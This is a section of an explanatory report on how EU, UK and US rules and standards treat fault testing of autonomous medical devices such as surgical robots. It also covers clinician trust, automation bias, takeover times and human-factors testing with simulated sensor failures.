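Annex I of the EU's Medical Device Regulation legally requires makers of programmable devices and software to take appropriate measures to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risks that follow from a single fault. Annex II requires the technical file to contain software test results, typically including those from tests in a simulated or actual user environment. Makers can therefore include the results of simulated fault tests in the file, though the Regulation doesn't specify which faults to simulate.

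A private organisation called a notified body usually reviews the evidence for devices above the lowest risk class. The Regulation places closed-loop treatment systems in the highest class when their built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Makers of devices in that class normally have to carry out clinical investigations, with some exceptions, so simulation alone would rarely be enough to put a new closed-loop device on sale. An autonomous surgical robot that chooses each cut from its camera images might belong in the same class, but this would depend on how the rule is interpreted, since its examples are closed-loop systems and automatic defibrillators.

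The AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that need outside review. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and mentions redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. The wording covers more than a single broken part and could easily include smoke, a dirty lens or a laboratory result from the wrong patient. But "as resilient as possible" does not define a passing result, so makers will depend on technical standards to turn it into tests.

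Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changes that would stop most of the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. Makers can't safely plan around a proposal, and the duty to deal with single faults applies in the meantime.

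### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the main law is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on an older EU directive with a similar single-fault requirement for programmable devices. The UK has no equivalent of Article 15.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024 to work out what evidence AI devices need. It chose five technologies for a pilot, including software to summarise radiology reports. Makers, the regulator and health-service experts examine problems together, such as how to detect false statements in generated text, and the MHRA can use what they learn in later guidance.

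A place in the Airlock is not permission to sell a device, but it could help assess tests that use simulated faults. A maker of diagnostic software and the MHRA could agree on a set of degraded images and check how well the software's results on them predicted its results in a working clinic. The AI Act provides for similar sandboxes in EU countries, where supervised tests under real conditions are possible.

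### Which rules cover an autonomous surgical robot

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Covers a surgical robot that chooses its own movements? |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and quality rules | Binding | Yes, but with no specific fault test |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Yes, including the duty to control single-fault risks |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | Binding | Yes, with a similar duty |
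| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet applicable to devices | Yes, if it uses AI and needs outside review |
| IEC 60601-1 | Standard | Yes |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Standard | Only a function that controls a body variable |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Final, not binding | Only a function that controls a body variable |
| FDA credibility guidance | Final, not binding | Covers physics-based simulators used to test it, but not standalone learned ones |
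| FDA surgical-robot draft | Draft, not binding | No, though some advice may be relevant |
| FDA generative-AI paper | Discussion only | Only if generative AI is integral to it, and it sets no requirements |

The binding rules are the least specific about testing. They require manufacturers to control the risk from a frozen camera, but they don't specify how many freezes to simulate, when to simulate them, or how closely the simulator must match real tissue.

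In the United States, a maker can raise these questions with FDA before running the tests, through a process called a Q-Submission. FDA encourages makers to use it to get feedback on how they plan to establish a simulator's credibility. It makes sense to include the fault list and pass criteria in the same submission. If a reviewer thinks that the list should include a bent mounting, or that halting 1 mm from an artery is too close, the maker can change the plan before it knows the results.

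## How clinicians judge the evidence and take over when a sensor fails

After regulators allow a device to be sold, clinicians still have to be willing to use it, and many devices rely on them to take over when a sensor fails. Researchers have often surveyed clinicians about automation, but few seem to have asked whether tests with simulated faults would persuade them to trust a device.

### Attitudes to automation and to simulation

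Most surveys measure whether people find automation useful or welcome. *Attitudes of Jordanian Anesthesiologists and Anesthesia Residents towards Artificial Intelligence* asked doctors at teaching hospitals to rate AI in different parts of care around an operation, from "not useful at all" to "very useful". *What About Automated Pain Recognition for Routine Clinical Use?* surveyed 102 of 179 anaesthesia staff at a hospital in Ulm, Germany (a 57% response rate), after showing them a video of a system that recognises pain. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, surveyed 197 healthcare workers and potential patients and found that people with a positive attitude to surgical robots were more willing to take part in robotic surgery. A doctor's positive attitude to a device does not imply a view on how its maker should test its response to a sensor failure such as a frozen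 camera.

Clinicians asked about full autonomy tend to want a person in charge. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (2026), a gynaecologist told interviewers that "physician supervision should always remain active", while engineers emphasised technical safeguards more. The robot was only a concept, so there were no test results to judge.

For *Mapping the use of computational modelling and simulation in clinics*, Lesage, Van Oudheusden and colleagues (2023) surveyed 163 clinicians about computer models, which respondents had used mainly for teaching and planning treatment. Average trust in the models was 6.6 out of 10. About 53% agreed that models of individual patients were accurate enough for clinical use, and 16% disagreed. Clinicians who had never used such models rated their accuracy more highly than those who had.

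When asked what evidence they would need to trust a model, survey respondents most often chose a good personal experience, closely followed by successful simulated trials. Only about a fifth chose regulatory approval. This result is fairly favourable to simulation, but the sample probably favoured simulation to begin with, because an institute devoted to modelling recruited the respondents and 70% of them had modelling experts on their teams. The reported 83% response rate is hard to interpret because some invitations went out through newsletters and social media. Only four respondents were anaesthetists and 11 were general surgeons, and the survey didn't ask about device failures.

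Personal experience is also a poor guide to rare faults. A surgeon who does 150 procedures a year would see unintended instrument operation about once in 11 years at the reported rate, though probably more often because it is under-reported. Until then, all of the surgeon's experience comes from operations without the fault.

### The 2015 workshop

In October 2015, the FDA brought clinicians, manufacturers and academics together to discuss closed-loop devices for critical care. Topics included automated anaesthesia, ventilation, and delivery of fluids and blood-pressure drugs (CPS-VO, *FDA Public Workshop*). Experts told the agency it needed regulators who thoroughly understood algorithms, according to The Gray Sheet's *To Best Oversee Physiological Closed-Loop Devices, FDA Needs Regulators Who ‘Get’ Algorithms*. Parvinian, Scully and colleagues (2018) later set out the discussion topics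 in a journal for anaesthetists, in *Regulatory Considerations for Physiological Closed-Loop Controlled Medical Devices*.

FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices uses feedback from the workshop and from meetings with companies. In it, FDA warns that automation can create hazards of its own, including flawed algorithms, devices whose workings users can't follow, and users who trust the device too much.

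### Why people miss a faulty reading

When a device works automatically, the clinician's job changes from acting to watching. FDA describes several problems that can follow. One is automation bias, the tendency to believe information from an automated system without checking it. For example, a nurse might accept a normal glucose reading even though the patient is sweating and confused, which are signs of low glucose. Another is complacency, which means watching the device less often or less carefully because it seems unlikely to be wrong.

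Loss of situational awareness means the clinician no longer knows the state of the patient or the device. For example, a doctor who has watched only a steady blood pressure may take over from an automatic pump without knowing how far it has raised the dose.

Clinicians can also lose skills if a device always makes the decisions. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (2026), patients doubted that surgeons who relied on a robot for large parts of an operation could finish it themselves after a malfunction.

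A more reliable device may make these problems worse, because nurses learn to check for false readings when they see one every week, but probably not when they see one every three years.

Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2014 experiment by Goddard that measured automation bias. Clinicians wrote prescriptions for 20 imaginary patients, then received computer advice that could be right or wrong and could change their answers. The advice improved decisions in 13.1% of cases, but in 5.2% the clinicians replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one. The 5.2% figure understates the danger of wrong advice because it is a share of all cases, including those with good advice. If the advice had been wrong in a quarter of cases, clinicians would have abandoned a correct answer in about 21% of the cases with wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites analyses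 in which clinicians overrode their own correct decisions to follow wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time.

PSQH also describes a mix-up between the drugs Dilantin and diltiazem. A nurse noticed that the display on a drug cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry in the patient's medication record, but trusted the display and made the error. The nurse would have passed a test that checked only whether users noticed a false reading.

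These examples concern prescriptions and drug records, so the percentages don't apply directly to a surgeon watching a robot. With autonomous diagnostic software such as IDx-DR, there may be nobody to take over, because the person operating the camera may not be able to recognise a wrong result.

### How long it takes to step in

A clinician has to notice the problem, understand it and act before it harms the patient. In the earlier example of a frozen position reading, the instrument reached the injury limit in 250 ms, too fast for anyone to intervene. When the simulated insulin pump jammed, low glucose took at least 37.5 minutes to develop, which leaves time for an alarm to wake a patient.

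Many operating-room emergencies fall between these extremes. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (2026), surgical teams practised responding to a simulated cardiac arrest. The average time to begin resuscitation fell from 58.2 seconds in the first round to 31.8 seconds in the third, and the standard deviation fell from 26.2 to 8.9 seconds. The smaller spread matters because a fallback has to work for slow teams too. Undocking, or detaching the robot from the patient, took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system.

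Teams would probably take longer to respond to a silent sensor failure than to a cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss. By the third round, the teams also knew what to expect. With a biased encoder, they would first have to realise that something was wrong.

Training may speed up the response partly by changing how the team works. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* (2024) describes 20 simulations by Zattoni and colleagues in which a team had to switch from robotic to open prostate surgery. The time needed to switch fell by 55.2%, and the team tended to make more errors when it took longer. About 70% of the errors were tasks done in the wrong order. After the first simulation, the team clarified roles and rearranged the operating theatre, so practice alone may not explain the improvement. A team in a hospital with a different layout might not be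 as fast.

Many hospitals have no agreed procedure for detaching a surgical robot from a patient in an emergency. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) surveyed 52 experts from ten countries, nearly all of them members of robotic surgery teams. Thirty-five had experienced at least one emergency undocking, but only 28 worked in a unit with a formal protocol. Over several rounds, the panel agreed on 37 statements about how to handle one. All 40 members who voted on whether to leave an arm in place while it is controlling bleeding agreed that it should stay until the team has another way to control the bleeding. This supports giving a robot's jaws a different fallback mode from its arms.

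The panel also agreed that, even in the most urgent cases, the bedside team should wait for the console surgeon's order before removing instruments. This could cause a delay if the surgeon's camera image has frozen, because the surgeon may be the last to realise that something is wrong. The panel's statements describe what experienced staff think a team should do, but the study did not show that following them makes patients safer.

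### Training teams with injected faults

Simulators can give staff experience of failures they would rarely meet in surgery. Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, built a trainer around a physical RAVEN II robot. A trainee uses two hand controllers to pick up a ring, pass it between the robot's arms and guide it along loops. The trainer can imitate three kinds of incident: a stop that a restart can fix, a permanent stop after a failure such as a broken encoder, and a sudden jump of an arm.

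In a demonstration, Li and colleagues corrupted the commands to a shoulder motor for 300 ms every eight seconds. The arm jumped four times, and the robot's safety checks stopped it only at the last jump. They warn that operators may not notice such short jumps or may mistake them for their own errors.

The trainer runs a computer model of the robot alongside the real one. If their instrument positions differ by more than 3 mm, the hand controllers push back to alert the operator. But even without a fault, the positions differed by an average of 2.43 mm (standard deviation 1.72 mm), so false alarms could be common. The difference was smaller when the robot scaled down the operator's movements more, as it did in the fault test.

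This warning would also miss a slowly drifting encoder, because the trainer compares the model with the robot's reported position, which the controller keeps on target even as the real arm moves away.

Li and colleagues showed that the trainer can reproduce a jump, but they reported no results from trainees, so their experiments don't show whether practising with it helps surgeons respond to one. They also said that the warning needed human-factors studies, which examine how people use a device.

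The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience automation failures, failed alarms and their own complacency during practice. A training simulator could run normally for an hour before giving a false reading, since a trainee who expects a fault every eight seconds has no chance to become complacent. A review of automation failures in anaesthesia, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Automation failures and patient safety*, recommends that staff train on automated equipment and show that they can use it safely.

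### Testing the person as well as the machine

Suppose a robot detects a frozen camera and hands control to the surgeon in all 3,000 simulated runs. An artery is bleeding, and the surgeon has 30 seconds to control it. The chance that a camera freeze injures the patient is

P(no handover) + P(handover) × P(surgeon too late)

By the rule of three, the 3,000 runs put the first term below about 0.1%. If surgeons respond too late 10% of the time, the total is still about 10%, and running 300,000 simulations would hardly change it. Adding a simulated surgeon who always responds in 20 seconds wouldn't help either, because the programmer would be assuming the result the test was supposed to measure.

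When a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, FDA recommends that the maker show through human-factors testing that this protection is adequate. In a simulated-use study, clinicians use the device in realistic conditions without putting a patient at risk. For example, they can operate a real infusion pump connected to a virtual patient, as in the hardware-in-the-loop setup described earlier. FDA says participants should receive training similar to that of actual users, and that researchers should design the scenarios and follow-up questions to detect automation bias and complacency.

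Small studies can miss a serious problem. If 20 clinicians all take over in time, the share of all clinicians who would take over too late could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that this share is below 1% would require about 300 clinicians, all taking over in time. Researchers could test each clinician several times, but people who have just seen one fault will be watching for the next.

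Clinicians who know they are in a study may also be unusually alert. FDA says that some errors in using automation may be hard to predict without testing in a clinical setting, and that tests during actual use may then be appropriate. But if a camera freezes in one in 500 operations, researchers would have to watch about 500 operations to expect a single takeover, and they couldn't ethically freeze the camera themselves.

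A practical compromise is to measure clinicians' response times in simulated use and include them in the automated fault tests. The tests should cover slow responses as well as the average.

### Whether animals or simulations should come first

One argument for testing on animals or patients first is that a living body can respond in ways nobody thought to simulate. In *Fully automated life support*, researchers ran several automatic treatment systems at once on healthy pigs and reported interactions between them that designers need to consider. A simulator can show such interactions only if its developers have modelled the processes behind them. Some clinicians surveyed by Lesage and colleagues wanted randomised trials or comparisons with clinical data before trusting a model.

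The argument for simulation is that it can include rare faults that trials and animal studies would miss. Chalumuri and colleagues warn that limited animal and clinical studies may not test closed-loop devices fully. If a camera freezes in one in 500 operations and the robot spends 1% of its time cutting beside an artery, a freeze would begin during that cutting in only about one in 50,000 operations.

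Researchers can test the worst simulated faults in animals, with a surgical team at the controls for some of the tests. The pig study did not allow people to intervene, so it couldn't show how well staff would take over. Even tests with a team might overstate how well surgeons would take over in a real operation, because the surgeons would know they were being tested on a pig.
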